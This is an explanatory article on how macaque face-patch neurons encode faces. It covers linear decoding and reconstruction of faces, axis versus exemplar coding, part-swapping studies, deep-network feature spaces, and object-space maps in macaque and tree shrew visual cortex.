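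Because neurons are noisy, 50 are not enough in practice. If the firing rates of A and B are each independently off by about 1 spike per second, the decoded width is off by about 0.29 standard deviations and the eye distance by 0.2. If B's weights were (4, 2) instead, nearly parallel to A's, these errors would grow to 0.9 and 1.4, about as large as the differences between people. Additional neurons help by covering directions along which the others barely distinguish faces. Neurons that repeat existing axes also help, because independent errors partly cancel. For example, a hundred copies of the original pair would reduce its errors tenfold.

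Chang and Tsao did not measure S and invert it. They learned the inverse map directly from the data:

1. They set aside one of the 2,000 faces.
2. For each of the 50 features, they used linear regression to find the 205 weights and one constant that best predicted the feature from the neurons' responses to the other 1,999 faces.
3. They applied these weights to the responses to the face they had set aside, which gave 50 predicted feature values.
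4. They drew the face with those values, using the active appearance model.

They repeated this for the other faces, so they always tested the decoder on a face that had played no part in fitting it.

### How accurate the reconstructions were

The active appearance model generates a plausible face from almost any reasonable list of 50 numbers, including a random one, so a realistic reconstruction is not necessarily accurate. Checking that it matches the face the monkey saw takes a separate test.

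Chang and Tsao first tested how well the neurons predicted each feature separately. Neurons in AM predicted appearance better than shape, and the reverse was true in ML/MF, in line with the neurons' preferred axes. Faces reconstructed from AM alone looked much like the originals, and adding ML/MF improved them.

To test identification, they drew a number of faces at random from the 2,000, took the reconstruction of one of them, and counted a success if the correct face was the closest to the reconstruction in the 50-dimensional space. With 40 faces to choose from and all 205 neurons, they succeeded about 75 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent by chance.

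This result is impressive, but it doesn't require a very precise reconstruction. In Chang and Tsao's units, a typical face is at a distance of 1 from the average, and two random faces are about 1.4 apart. A reconstruction that lies in exactly the right direction from the average, but only half as far out as the real face, would be 0.5 from the correct face and about 1.1 from a typical wrong one. So a decoder can miss much of what makes a face distinctive and still pick it out from 39 random alternatives, though distinguishing siblings would be harder.

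Distance in face space may not match how similar faces look to people, so Chang and Tsao also tested the reconstructions on 78 people recruited online. Each trial showed a reconstruction, the original face and another face, and the participant chose which of the two faces looked more like the reconstruction. In a harder version, the other face was the one closest to the reconstruction out of 39 random faces.

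| Method of choosing | Alternatives | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in face space | 40 random faces | About 75% | 2.5% |
| Human judgement | The correct face and a random one | 88.3% | 50% |
| Human judgement | The correct face and the closest of 39 others | 69.6% | 50% |

A participant who judged purely by distance in face space would have scored about 75 percent, because in about a quarter of these trials the wrong face was closer to the reconstruction than the correct one. Chang and Tsao attribute the gap between this and the actual score of 69.6 percent to noise in people's decisions.

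Using populations of 99 neurons each, Chang and Tsao identified faces better from a mixture of ML/MF and AM neurons than from neurons of either stage alone, so the benefit of combining the patches did not come only from having more neurons. This would be expected if the two stages carry complementary information about shape and appearance.

A simpler way to decode a face is to look up the known face that evoked the most similar pattern of firing. Chang and Tsao tried this and also averaged the 50 faces with the most similar patterns. Both methods did much worse than linear regression. In a space with so many dimensions, even the best match among 1,999 faces is usually not very close to a new face. Regression estimates each feature separately, so it can reconstruct combinations of features that the monkeys had never seen.

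To find how many dimensions of the AM code are useful for identifying faces, Chang and Tsao simulated 99 axis neurons with the preferred axes, sparseness and noise of the real AM neurons. They reduced the responses to a limited number of principal components and trained classifiers to pick out one face from 200. The error was lowest with 23 components and significantly higher with 17, so they estimated that at least 18 dimensions are useful. That is well below the 47 significant components they had found in the axes themselves, presumably because the weakest ones carry too little signal to help.

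They also decoded profile faces, using 46 AM neurons and a single linear model for both views. The model identified frontal and profile faces well above chance, even when the alternatives included both views. This is stronger evidence for an abstract code than the frontal reconstructions. All the frontal faces had the same pose, so a weighted sum of pixel values might also have predicted many of their features, but it would presumably do much worse if the same weights had to work for profiles too.

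Chang and Tsao wrote that about 200 cells suffice to decode any human face. The faces they decoded all came from the 50-dimensional space, which cannot represent every detail of a real photograph. Researchers later used the units of a generative network as features and made reconstructions from only twelve neurons, so the number 200 is not fundamental either.

### Neurons recorded one after another

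Chang and Tsao recorded the neurons one after another in two monkeys and combined the responses afterwards, so the decoder used a pattern of activity that never occurred in either animal. This works because every neuron was tested with the same faces, but it changes the noise. If a monkey becomes drowsy, many of its neurons may fire less at the same time, and adding more neurons does not average this out. In recordings from different days, these shared fluctuations become independent and partly cancel. The decoder's 75 percent accuracy may therefore be higher than 205 neurons in one brain would allow from a single glimpse of a face. It could also be lower, since a decoder fitted to simultaneous recordings can learn to subtract fluctuations that many neurons share.

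Newer electrodes have largely removed the practical obstacle. Trautmann, Hesse and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*, inserted one probe into ML and another into AF and recorded from 1,127 units in a single session, 558 of them face-selective. Just over half of the units were single neurons, and each of the rest combined signals from a few neighbouring neurons that could not be separated. The team estimates that collecting the same data with single electrodes would have taken about two years. Simultaneous recording also makes it possible to follow the response to a single presentation of a face over time, and researchers have since compared reconstructions from the early and late parts of the response.

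### Two faces at once

Faces often appear together outside the laboratory. Bao and Tsao recorded from ML while showing monkeys 1,000 pairs of faces, arranged side by side or one above the other. They used a smaller face space, with three dimensions for shape and three for appearance, and measured each neuron's tuning to each face in the pair.

The visual system sends each half of the scene mainly to the opposite side of the brain. With the faces side by side, the neurons responded as if only the face on the side opposite them were there. Their tuning to that face was 96 percent as steep as when it appeared alone. Their tuning to the other face was essentially zero, even though they were clearly tuned to faces in that position when nothing else was on the screen. With one face above the other, tuning was 45 percent as steep as normal for the upper face and 58 percent for the lower one, close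 to what simple averaging predicts.

Bao and Tsao explain both results with normalisation, in which the activity of a neuron's neighbours divides its response. For two faces of equal contrast, their model is roughly

R = (w1A + w2B) / (w1 + w2)

where A and B are the neuron's responses to each face alone, and w1 and w2 measure how strongly each face drives the surrounding neurons. If w1 is much larger than w2, the response is close to A. If they are equal, it is the average of the two.

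Decoding followed the same pattern. Using neurons in one hemisphere, a linear decoder recovered the features of the face on the opposite side very well but could not recover those of the other face. For vertical pairs, it did worse on both. The axis model explains why. Because a neuron's tuning is linear, its response to a face midway between two others is the average of its responses to those two. If neurons also average their responses to two faces shown together, the pair produces the same population response as a single blend of them, and no decoder can tell from that response which two faces were shown.

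People seem to make a similar mistake. Bao and Tsao cite an experiment in which viewers' perception of two facial expressions shifted towards the average when one face was above the other in the same half of the visual field, but not when the faces were in opposite halves. The resemblance is suggestive, but Bao and Tsao's monkeys only fixated a spot and never reported what they saw.

### Whether the information is present, readable or used

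Chang and Tsao's reconstructions support two claims, at least for synthetic faces and responses averaged over several presentations. The first is that the neurons' responses contain information about which face is present. The second, stronger claim is that this information is linearly readable, meaning that a weighted sum of firing rates is enough to extract it. The reconstructions don't support the still stronger claim that the brain reads the information this way.

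We learn little from the first claim alone, because the light-sensitive cells of the eye also contain all the visual information the brain will ever get about a face. The face patches are interesting because the format is linear. But as *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* argues, how much information a signal makes available depends on the decoding method, and the method that matters is the one a receiver in the brain would use. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) reject the common assumption that decodable information is strong evidence of what a pattern of activity represents. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) similarly argues that decoders reveal what the brain computes but not how.

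Reconstructing faces with a linear decoder doesn't establish axis coding. Chang and Tsao simulated 2,000 exemplar neurons, which each responded according to a face's distance from a stored face, and applied principal component analysis to their responses. Linear combinations of the 50 features fitted the first 40 components very well, so a linear decoder could also reconstruct faces from a population of such neurons. The evidence for axis coding is the flat tuning in the null space, and the reconstructions add little to it.

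Rossion and Taubert object that nothing was shown to make the approach fail, in decoding as elsewhere, and ask whether failure is even possible in such a high-dimensional space. It is possible, because Bao and Tsao's decoder, which used the same kind of neurons and the same method, failed completely on the second face of a horizontal pair. The exemplar model and the eigenface features also fit less well, but those fits concern the prediction of firing rates, not the decoding of faces.

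Their example of a space made from pictures of round fruit is harder to answer, because face cells do respond, though weakly, to apples and clocks. A decoder might well recover some features of fruit from those responses. Chang and Tsao also reported no comparison with neurons outside the face patches. Without one, the reconstructions can't show that this code is special to faces or to this part of the brain.

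Rossion and Taubert also wonder why decoding should benefit from combining neurons from two monkeys' brains. It helps because regression requires only that neurons respond consistently to the same pictures, and neurons from a second animal add more axes and more independent noise. The decoder therefore measures the information in a sample of neurons and does not model anything that happens inside one monkey.

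### Whether monkeys use these neurons to recognise faces

A more basic objection is that macaques may not recognise individuals by their faces in the way people do. Rossion and Taubert note that trained monkeys do much worse when shown new photographs, which suggests that they had learned cues in particular images. People are much worse at recognising faces upside down, but Rossion and Taubert find no convincing evidence that this is true of monkeys. Recognising individuals in humans also depends on the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain that macaques lack.

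A study of humans and marmosets, small monkeys more distantly related to us than macaques are, gives some reason for caution about this argument. In *Humans and marmosets share similar face recognition signatures*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2024) designed a task in which only the three-dimensional shape of a face was informative. Pose and lighting varied, so matching images would not be enough. They report similar patterns of performance in the two species. That makes it less plausible that fine face discrimination is uniquely human, but it doesn't show what macaques do. Extending Chang and Tsao's conclusions to human face recognition requires evidence from humans.

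Even if macaques do recognise faces, they might use other neurons. Rossion and Taubert compare the reconstructions to decoding spoken words from a monkey's auditory cortex. This might work well, because different words evoke different patterns there, but it would explain nothing about how people understand language. They also point out that removing the superior temporal sulcus severely impaired monkeys' ability to tell where a face was looking, but had only a small effect on recognising individuals. Many of the recorded cells might serve to detect gaze direction and carry information about identity incidentally.

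*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that decoding alone cannot establish that a task requires the decoded information, so one has to intervene. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) trained two macaques to classify degraded images as faces or non-faces and passed small currents through neurons in the temporal lobe. This shifted the monkeys' judgements, and the size of the shift depended on how face-selective the stimulated site was. *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior* later reported that silencing ML impaired detection. Neither experiment required the monkeys to tell one face from another.

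Sebastian Moeller and colleagues tested whether activity in the face patches affects perception in *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* (2017). According to Caltech, they trained a monkey to look left if two successive images were identical and right if they differed. When they stimulated a face patch while the monkey was viewing the second of two identical faces, it almost always reported a difference. So activity in the face patches affects how a face looks to the monkey, contrary to the suggestion that these neurons might be irrelevant to perceiving faces.

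The monkey may have seen a distorted face rather than a different individual, since either would count as different. Human patients can describe the effect. In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, a man received stimulation at a face-selective site in the fusiform gyrus while looking at faces, including his own in a mirror. He said that features turned into a cartoon and that one eye "became someone else's". Both descriptions seem to fit a distorted face better than a change to another person.

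Stimulating a face patch can also affect how a monkey perceives other objects. Moeller and colleagues altered perception of apples, and of some objects that did not activate the stimulated patch at all. *It is not just the category* reports that stimulating a body-selective patch also affected judgements of inanimate objects, and that the effect depended on where the response targets were on the screen.

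Electrical current also excites many neurons with different preferred axes at once, so it cannot test whether the brain reads the code linearly. Testing this would require shifting the population's activity along one chosen direction in face space and checking whether the monkey's judgement of the face shifts the same way. A less invasive test would be to record a few hundred neurons at once while a monkey identifies faces. If the brain uses something like the linear decoder, when the monkey mistakes one face for another, the decoded face should tend to err toward that other face.

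## Which features the axes are made of

A neuron's preferred axis is a list of weights on features, so it is defined only relative to the features an experimenter has chosen. How well a single projection predicts the neuron's firing also depends on those features. In the 2017 data, switching from the active appearance model to eigenfaces nearly halved the variance that the axis model explained.

That comparison favoured the active appearance model because Chang and Tsao had used it to generate the test faces. Its 50 numbers described each face completely, while eigenfaces could only approximate it. A fairer comparison needs photographs of real people, which none of the models generated.

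### Photographs instead of synthetic faces

Chang, Egger, Vetter and Tsao (2021) recorded from 159 AM neurons in two macaques viewing 2,100 such photographs. They compared the active appearance model with three-dimensional face models, eigenfaces, recognition networks and generative networks. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) reused the recordings in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, which also describes the photographs. These came from seven public collections and were all frontal, in greyscale and normally lit, without beards, headgear or strong expressions. The macaques saw each photograph three to five times, for 150 milliseconds each time.

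*Information-theoretical analysis of the neural code for decoupled face representation* (Ibáñez-Berganza, Lucibello and colleagues, 2024) cites a computational study in which the active appearance model outperformed most standard deep networks on face cell data. According to Higgins and colleagues, a generative network called a β-VAE matched the active appearance model when both used few dimensions. The full active appearance model has more dimensions than the full β-VAE and explained more of the data.

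A regression with more features has more information to draw on, but also more opportunities to fit noise. Higgins and colleagues therefore limited each model to 50 features to make their own comparison fair. One recognition network had 4,096 units in its last hidden layer, so they used either its leading principal components or a subset of the units.

The benchmark was how well groups of 10 to 50 recorded neurons predicted the activity of all 159. Neither the active appearance model nor principal component analysis of the images, which is essentially the eigenface method, differed significantly from this benchmark. The β-VAE explained less of the neurons' activity than either model. So eigenfaces no longer look like a poor model when the faces are real photographs. But the result for principal component analysis (p = 0.017) is non-significant only under a strict threshold of 0.01, and two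 models that both resemble a benchmark can still differ from each other.

A theoretical argument also favors separating shape from appearance, which the active appearance model does and eigenfaces do not. Ibáñez-Berganza and colleagues calculated how many bits it takes to store a set of faces at a given precision, including the bits for the model itself. Separating shape from appearance took fewer bits in total, even though it requires storing landmark positions as well as images, because faces warped to a standard shape resemble each other more and need fewer components. The saving grew with image resolution and was especially large for new expressions of people already in the training set. Such a code could therefore benefit the brain, but the calculation is not evidence that the brain uses one.

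### Features that a network learns

People designed the active appearance model by hand, whereas a brain has to learn its features from experience, as does a network trained to recognise faces. In *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing*, Raman and Hosoya (2020) repeated four published monkey experiments using the units of such networks in place of neurons.

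Raman and Hosoya's approach is a more direct comparison than regression, which can combine many units into a "synthetic neuron" that resembles none of them. A good fit then partly reflects the regression itself. In their approach, a clear mismatch in tuning is strong evidence against a model, but a match is weaker evidence for it because quite different models can pass the same test.

The main network had seven layers and had learned to identify 2,622 people. Three of the experiments covered head orientation, shape and appearance, and cartoon faces. The fourth used mosaic-like faces made of 11 parts, each with its own brightness. When monkeys were tested in that experiment, most ML neurons preferred particular contrasts involving the eyes or nose, such as one part being darker than another.

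| Property | Layers closest to AM | Layers closest to ML |
|---|---|---|
| Head orientation and identity | Top | Middle |
| Tolerance of changes in size | Top | Top |
| Preference for shape or appearance | Upper | Bottom |
| Similar axes for frontal and profile faces | Top | Not compared |
| Cartoon features | Not compared | Lower |
| Contrast between face parts | Not compared | No good match |

On the index that runs from −1 for appearance to 1 for shape, AM neurons averaged −0.19, and the network's fifth and seventh layers averaged −0.15 and −0.27. ML neurons averaged 0.29, and the closest layer, the first, averaged only 0.12. In the mosaic experiment, the network's units mostly preferred contrasts involving the forehead, the largest part of the face.

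Changing the number of layers or filters did not fix the networks' mismatch with ML. Raman and Hosoya suggest that shape is relatively unimportant for telling people apart, so a network trained only to do that represents shape poorly. If so, the middle patches presumably serve some other purpose as well. Another possible reason is that the networks lack feedback connections, which are found throughout the visual system. The monkey experiments may also have sampled different groups of cells within ML, in which case we shouldn't expect any single layer to match them all.

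Two further results complicate the match with AM. Networks trained on general photographs, or only on flowers, showed a similar pattern, though it was weaker, especially for view tolerance. This suggests that some of the agreement comes from features useful for any image, which is relevant to Rossion and Taubert's question about a space made from round fruit. Ramps along the spike-triggered average, with flat tuning at right angles to it, also appeared in the lower layers, whose units detect simple local patterns. The ramp-and-flat test therefore shows how a unit combines features but not how complex they are.

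### Swapping parts between faces

Perhaps, then, a neuron in AM responds mainly to one region of the face. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022) tested this with photographs of ten macaques. They cut out the eyes, mouth, outer face and body and recombined them into realistic hybrids, such as one with the eyes of monkey 9 and the mouth of monkey 4. "Eyes" here means the whole upper part of the inner face, including the brows and forehead, and "mouth" includes the nose and jaw.

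The four kinds of swap were eyes with mouths, inner with outer faces, heads with bodies, and whole monkeys with background scenes. Each produced 100 combinations. With the separate parts and three sizes, this came to 1,350 images, and each image had to be presented at least ten times per neuron. The team implanted fine wires that could follow the same neuron for one to two weeks, and recorded from 208 face-selective neurons, 80 in AM and 128 in AF.

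The researchers divided the variation in each neuron's firing into shares due to each of two face parts and a share due to their interaction, meaning the effect of the particular combination. The eyes accounted for about 38 percent of one AM neuron's variance, the mouth for 2 percent, and the interaction for at most 2 percent. The neuron's response to a pair of eyes hardly changed when those eyes appeared in a different head, body or scene.

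Most AM neurons (46 of 80) were selective for the eyes. AF was more varied, with many cells selective for the mouth at one recording site and for the outer face at others. Interactions were small everywhere. In a follow-up experiment, the team transplanted eyes into complete pictures of other monkeys, and the eyes still dominated the responses even when they made up only 0.3 percent of the image.

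Like many researchers, Waidmann and colleagues had instead expected later patches to combine the parts that earlier patches had analysed, because people recognise faces partly by the arrangement of the features.

*Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (Sharma, Vinken and colleagues, 2024) provides similar evidence from recordings in the central and anterior temporal lobe of eight monkeys. Face-selective sites fired more to objects that happened to look like faces than to similar objects that did not. When the team showed each quarter of a picture alone and added up the four responses, the sum retained 78 percent of this preference at central sites and 63 percent at anterior ones. On their own, the quarters containing the "eyes" retained 75 percent at central sites and 78 percent at anterior ones. The anterior figure was higher than for all four quarters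 together, presumably because the others added variation without adding much selectivity. For human viewers, by contrast, the illusion nearly vanished when they saw only the "eye" quarters.

### Why adding up parts is compatible with an axis

Preferring parts to wholes may sound like the opposite of projecting a whole face onto an axis, but the mathematics is the same. Let e be the list of features that describe the eyes and m the list for the mouth. The axis equation, leaving out the curve g, becomes

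r = ce·e + cm·m + c0

where ce and cm are the neuron's weights on the two parts. Exchanging one mouth for another changes the second term by the same amount whatever the eyes are, so the interaction is zero. This is true of any axis in this space. If cm is zero, the neuron responds only to the eyes, and every change to the mouth lies in its null space.

A neuron that detects a conjunction behaves very differently. Suppose it fires only when the eyes of monkey 9 appear with the mouth of monkey 9, which is one of the 100 combinations. These are the shares of variance that a noiseless version of each neuron would show, assuming that eyes and mouths vary equally:

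| Hypothetical neuron | Eyes | Mouth | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis with weights on the eyes only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Axis with equal weights on both parts | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Fires to one pair of eyes with one mouth | 9% | 9% | 82% |

Axis coding therefore predicts the small interactions, which are evidence against detectors for particular whole faces. The recordings add new information about whether one part dominates, which axis coding does not predict.

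The curve g makes that finding more convincing. If a neuron with equal weights has a high threshold, the mouth affects its response only when the eyes have already brought the total close to the threshold, which produces an interaction. Many AM neurons respond to only a few faces, as if they had high thresholds. Small interactions in these neurons suggest that their weights are concentrated on one part.

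However, part-swapping can't show that the tuning to that part is a ramp, because the ten pairs of eyes are separate examples that do not lie along a line. An exemplar neuron whose response falls in proportion to the squared distance from a stored face would also show no interaction, because squared distances add up part by part.

One successful model of local features is closer to exemplar coding. For each recording site, Owaki, Vidal-Naquet and colleagues (2018), in *Searching for visual features that explain response variance of face neurons*, searched 560,000 fragments of natural images for the one whose similarity to each test picture best matched the site's responses. Similarity fell with distance from the fragment, so the model was tuned to a stored part. The best fragments explained 45 percent of the variance on average in a set of 104 pictures. When the team chose a fragment using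 one set of pictures and tested it on 500 new ones, the correlation was 0.53, or about 28 percent of the variance.

A preference for the eyes is also consistent with the oblique axes that Chang and Tsao found. A neuron that responds only to the eyes must combine many components of the active appearance model, with weights that make their effects on the rest of the face cancel.

The results hint at loose axis alignment, since random axes would usually spread their weight across the eyes, mouth and outer face. But the upper face can vary in many ways, so a neuron restricted to it could still have almost any axis within that region. About a third of the face-selective neurons (73 of 208) belonged to none of the three part-selective groups.

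The experiment also varied the arrangement of the parts very little. Waidmann and colleagues scaled the photographs so that the distance between the eyes was always the same, and cut out the eyes and mouths with fixed windows, so they could easily have missed tuning to the spacing between parts. Such tuning could still fit axis coding, because the vertical distance between eyes and mouth is the height of one minus the height of the other, a weighted sum with weights of 1 and −1. However, the responses to the parts of the illusory faces did not quite add up to the response to the whole, so configuration may contribute something that no weighted sum of separate parts can capture.

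### Why different feature spaces often fit equally well

Two spaces can use very different features and still predict neurons equally well. Suppose one describes a face by the list f and the other by h = Mf + b, where M is a table of numbers with an inverse and b is a fixed list. Then for any axis c in the first space

c·f = d·h + constant, with d = (M⁻¹)ᵀc

(The raised T swaps the table's rows and columns.) As with the rotation of face width and eye distance, the two axis models make identical predictions when the data are unlimited. With limited data, their predictions can differ slightly because fitting procedures treat large and small features differently.

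Real feature spaces are rarely exact linear transformations of each other, but they can come close when the faces do not vary much. One example is the ratio of a face's width to its height, where each has an average of 1. If a face is 5 percent wider and 5 percent shorter than average, the ratio is 0.05 above and below 1, or 1.05/0.95, which is about 1.105. The linear approximation, 1 + 0.05 + 0.05, gives 1.10. If a face is 50 percent wider and 50 percent shorter, the ratio is 3 but the approximation gives 2. An experimenter would therefore need extreme faces like the second to tell whether a neuron encodes the ratio or a weighted sum of width and height.

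Several results suggest that frontal faces in even lighting mostly stay within the range where such approximations work. In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, linear decoders recovered the three-dimensional shape of a face from the features of five different networks, with errors in similar places. Principal components of the pixels did about as well as the best networks. *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance* (Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues, 2022) compared 16 models with people's judgements of how different two faces look. The models' predictions correlated with each other at 0.81 on average, and several very different models predicted the judgements about equally well, including a face-recognition network and the active appearance model.

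A linear fit can distinguish two spaces that contain the same information if the relation between them is strongly nonlinear. *Brain2GAN* (Dado, Papale and colleagues, 2024) used StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic faces. StyleGAN converts one list of numbers, z, nonlinearly into another, w, and generates the face from w. Since z determines w, z contains everything needed to specify the picture, but w predicted neural activity significantly better. The recordings came from three visual areas in a single macaque, so they show that the format of the features matters but don't establish which format the face patches use.

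The choice of faces can determine whether an experiment distinguishes between models. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, trained six networks with the same architecture on different tasks and images, and compared them with the judgements of 864 people. No two networks differed significantly in how well they matched these judgements for randomly chosen frontal faces. The team then used optimisation to find pairs of faces on which the networks disagreed. For these pairs, two of the six networks matched people's judgements clearly less well than the others.

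The networks differed more in how well they matched human judgements when the heads were turned. Two networks did best on these images, one trained to recover the shape, texture, pose and lighting of synthetic faces and the other to compress and reconstruct photographs. On photorealistic faces, a network trained to identify people from photographs did best overall. So a network that clearly does best on one set of pictures may not do best on another. These comparisons also used human judgements, not recordings from face cells.

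The same approach would work on a single AM neuron. An experimenter could fit the neuron's axis in two competing spaces, then generate faces whose projections onto the axis are the same in one space but very different in the other. If the neuron responds equally to all of them, the first space describes it better. Chang and Tsao engineered faces with a constant projection in one space, but did not compare that space with a second in this way.

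Changing the pictures can also change the axis. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* describes faces and other objects in one 60-dimensional space taken from an object-recognition network. It fits two axes for each face cell, one to the cell's responses to faces and the other to its responses to objects. Across 151 cells, the two axes' weights on the first dimension correlated at only 0.16.

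## Axis coding tested on objects, in other species and in humans

The axis equation is not specific to faces. If f lists the features of a chair, c·f is still a projection onto an axis, so neurons outside the face patches could use the same code. Testing this requires a feature space that covers chairs, spiders and radios as well as faces. The 58 landmarks used for faces cannot define that space because they don't have counterparts on all of these objects.

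### A space for objects in general

Bao, She, McGill and Tsao (2020), in *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, took their features from AlexNet, an eight-layer network trained to classify photographs. They ran 1,224 pictures (51 objects from 24 angles each) through the network and applied principal component analysis to the activity of its sixth layer, fc6. The first 50 components kept 85 percent of the variance, so each picture became a list of 50 numbers, like a face in the active appearance model. They chose fc6 because it gave the most accurate decoding of objects from the neurons, so they selected the space partly to suit the data.

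Bao and colleagues then fitted an axis to each cell in several parts of the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the part of the temporal lobe that contains the face patches. Their decoding analysis combined 482 cells, nearly all from outside the face patches. On average, the axis explained 49.1 percent of the variance in a cell's responses. Noise limited any model to 87.8 percent, so the axis model captured 56 percent of the explainable variance, a figure they report for 29 cells. Chang and Tsao had reached 80 percent, but with synthetic faces generated from the same features their model used.

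An exemplar model can also fit fairly well, so the variance explained does not show which code the cells use. Bao and colleagues therefore examined each cell's tuning along the direction orthogonal to its preferred axis that accounted for the most variability in object space. They also fitted a model with squared terms, which should capture the curved tuning that exemplar coding predicts. The squared terms were negligible, averaging 2.8 percent of the size of the linear ones. This tests the null space, but it covers only one orthogonal direction per cell and lacks the images designed for individual neurons that made the 2017 experiment so convincing.

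### Face patches as one quadrant of a map

The project began in a part of IT cortex with no known function. According to Caltech Magazine's *Object Lesson*, Pinglei Bao electrically stimulated one site there, scanned the monkey's brain to see what else became active, and found three connected regions, which he called the "no man's land network". Its neurons responded to spiders, helicopters and chairs, which have little in common except thin protrusions, but hardly responded to faces. When Bao later looked at the principal components of AlexNet's activity, one of them sorted pictures in the same way.

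The first two components separate spiky objects from stubby ones and, roughly, animate objects from inanimate ones. Three of the resulting quadrants matched networks that the laboratory already knew:

| | Animate | Inanimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stubby | Face patches | No known region |
| Spiky | Body patches | No man's land network |

Bao showed the monkeys objects from the empty quadrant, such as radios and cups, and found another network of regions that responded to them. I put more weight on this than on the variance explained, because the feature space predicted regions that nobody had looked for. The map also repeats at three successive stages of IT cortex, and cells at later stages tolerate changes in viewing angle better, as they do in the face patches.

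On this account, a face patch is the part of the map where the neurons' axes point towards round, animate things. Bao and colleagues tested whether the map depended on recognisable categories by making "fake objects" that projected strongly onto each quadrant. Those in the face quadrant did not look like real faces, but brain scans using the fake objects still supported the same four-part arrangement.

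The map is coarse, though. Cells cluster anatomically by their weights on the first two dimensions, but Bao and colleagues found no clustering on the other 48. With a different set of 1,593 images, the second dimension separated curved shapes from rectilinear ones and no longer clearly separated animate from inanimate. Because a dimension's meaning can change with the image set, these dimensions are a poor standard for axis alignment, and the map does not show that single neurons carry single meaningful features.

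### Predicting a preference for faces without showing any

If a face cell has one axis in object space, an experimenter should be able to find the axis with objects alone and then predict the response to faces. Suppose that a cell's firing rate is

r = 12 − 3 × spikiness + 2 × animacy

| Object | Spikiness | Animacy | Spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Spider | 2 | 1 | 8 |
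| Apple | −2 | −1 | 16 |
| Face | −2 | 2 | 22 |

The first three rows are enough to work out both weights and the constant. With these values, the predicted response to a face is 22 spikes per second, higher than the response to any of the objects.

Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, found a similar result in real neurons. They recorded in and around macaque face patches while showing hundreds of objects. The cells' responses to non-face objects were graded, and the pattern of those responses predicted how strongly each cell preferred faces. Colour and simple shape properties did not account for the relationship. The objects also provided information about the cells' tuning that faces did not.

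This is hard to explain if face cells detect something only faces have, such as two eyes above a mouth, because they should then respond about equally to a clock and a chair. It is also relevant to Rossion and Taubert's question about round fruit, because under the object-space account a face cell's responses to fruit should reflect the same axis as its responses to faces.

This doesn't establish axis coding, however. An exemplar neuron with a stored face would also fire more to a round clock than to a chair, because the clock is closer to that face. A cell's preference for faces over objects also doesn't show which faces it prefers. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, axes fitted to objects consistently pointed towards the face quadrant, while axes fitted to faces were more diverse.

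### The same test in tree shrews

Tree shrews are small mammals with sharp eyesight and are among the closest living relatives of primates. In *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew*, Lanfranchi, Wekselblatt and colleagues (2025) recorded from five areas of the animals' visual cortex and from the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that sends signals to the cortex. They used the same 1,593 pictures as the macaque work and the first 50 components of fc6, which makes the two species unusually easy to compare.

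In the tree shrew, neurons in all six areas had ramp-shaped tuning along their preferred axes and flat tuning along the longest orthogonal axis. Object decoding was most accurate from V2, the second visual area of the cortex, where accuracy was comparable to that of posterior IT cortex in macaques and much higher than that of macaque V2. Strongly face-selective cells also appeared from V2 onwards. The tree shrew seems to reach this kind of representation one step after the primary visual cortex (V1), while the macaque takes several steps.

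All six areas passed the test, but they include V1, where many cells respond to simple edges, so passing is weaker evidence for axis coding than it seems. If a cell fires at random, a regression with 50 features and 1,593 pictures will still explain about 3 percent of its variance by chance (50/1,592). If the same data are used for the fit and the plot, the cell's responses will rise slightly along the fitted axis. They will look flat in other directions because the cell isn't tuned to anything.

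Flat tuning is therefore more informative when the preferred axis predicts responses to new pictures well. In tree shrews, the share of response variation that depended on the picture fell markedly after V2, so the flat curves from V2 deserve more weight than those from later areas. Even in V2, AlexNet's intermediate layers explained the responses better than fc6 did. As in Raman and Hosoya's networks, ramped and flat tuning curves do not show that a neuron's features are complex.

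### Axes with a suppressing end

A neuron that encodes an axis should have a least preferred kind of picture as well as a most preferred one. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) looked for both in macaque V1 and in V4, an area roughly midway between V1 and IT cortex. They recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 while monkeys viewed thousands of photographs, then trained "digital twins", networks that predict each neuron's response to any picture. They kept the 443 V1 and 205 V4 neurons whose responses the twins predicted well enough, and used the twins to estimate those neurons' responses to 1.2 million photographs.

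Many neurons fired steadily to a blank screen instead of staying silent until the right feature appeared, and pictures could raise or lower their firing. Karantzas and colleagues classed 315 of the V1 neurons and 168 of the V4 neurons as having such graded responses. For these neurons, the least effective pictures resembled each other about as much as the most effective ones did. In V4, for example, one arrangement of contours or colours might excite a cell and a different one suppress it. The recordings supported the twins' predictions, since the test photograph with the lowest predicted response usually evoked a response below baseline.

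To measure how responses vary between the two ends, the team described each picture by its similarity to the neuron's most activating picture, m, and to its least activating picture, l. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two lists of features, taken from a network fine-tuned to match human judgements. If f, m and l all have length 1, these cosines are dot products, and a weighted sum of them is a projection onto one axis:

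a(m·f) − b(l·f) = (am − bl)·f

This is an axis model whose axis must lie in the plane of the two pictures, m and l. It explained 23 percent of the variance for graded V4 neurons and 13 percent for the sparser ones. Replacing m and l with random pictures reduced these figures to 4 and 2 percent.

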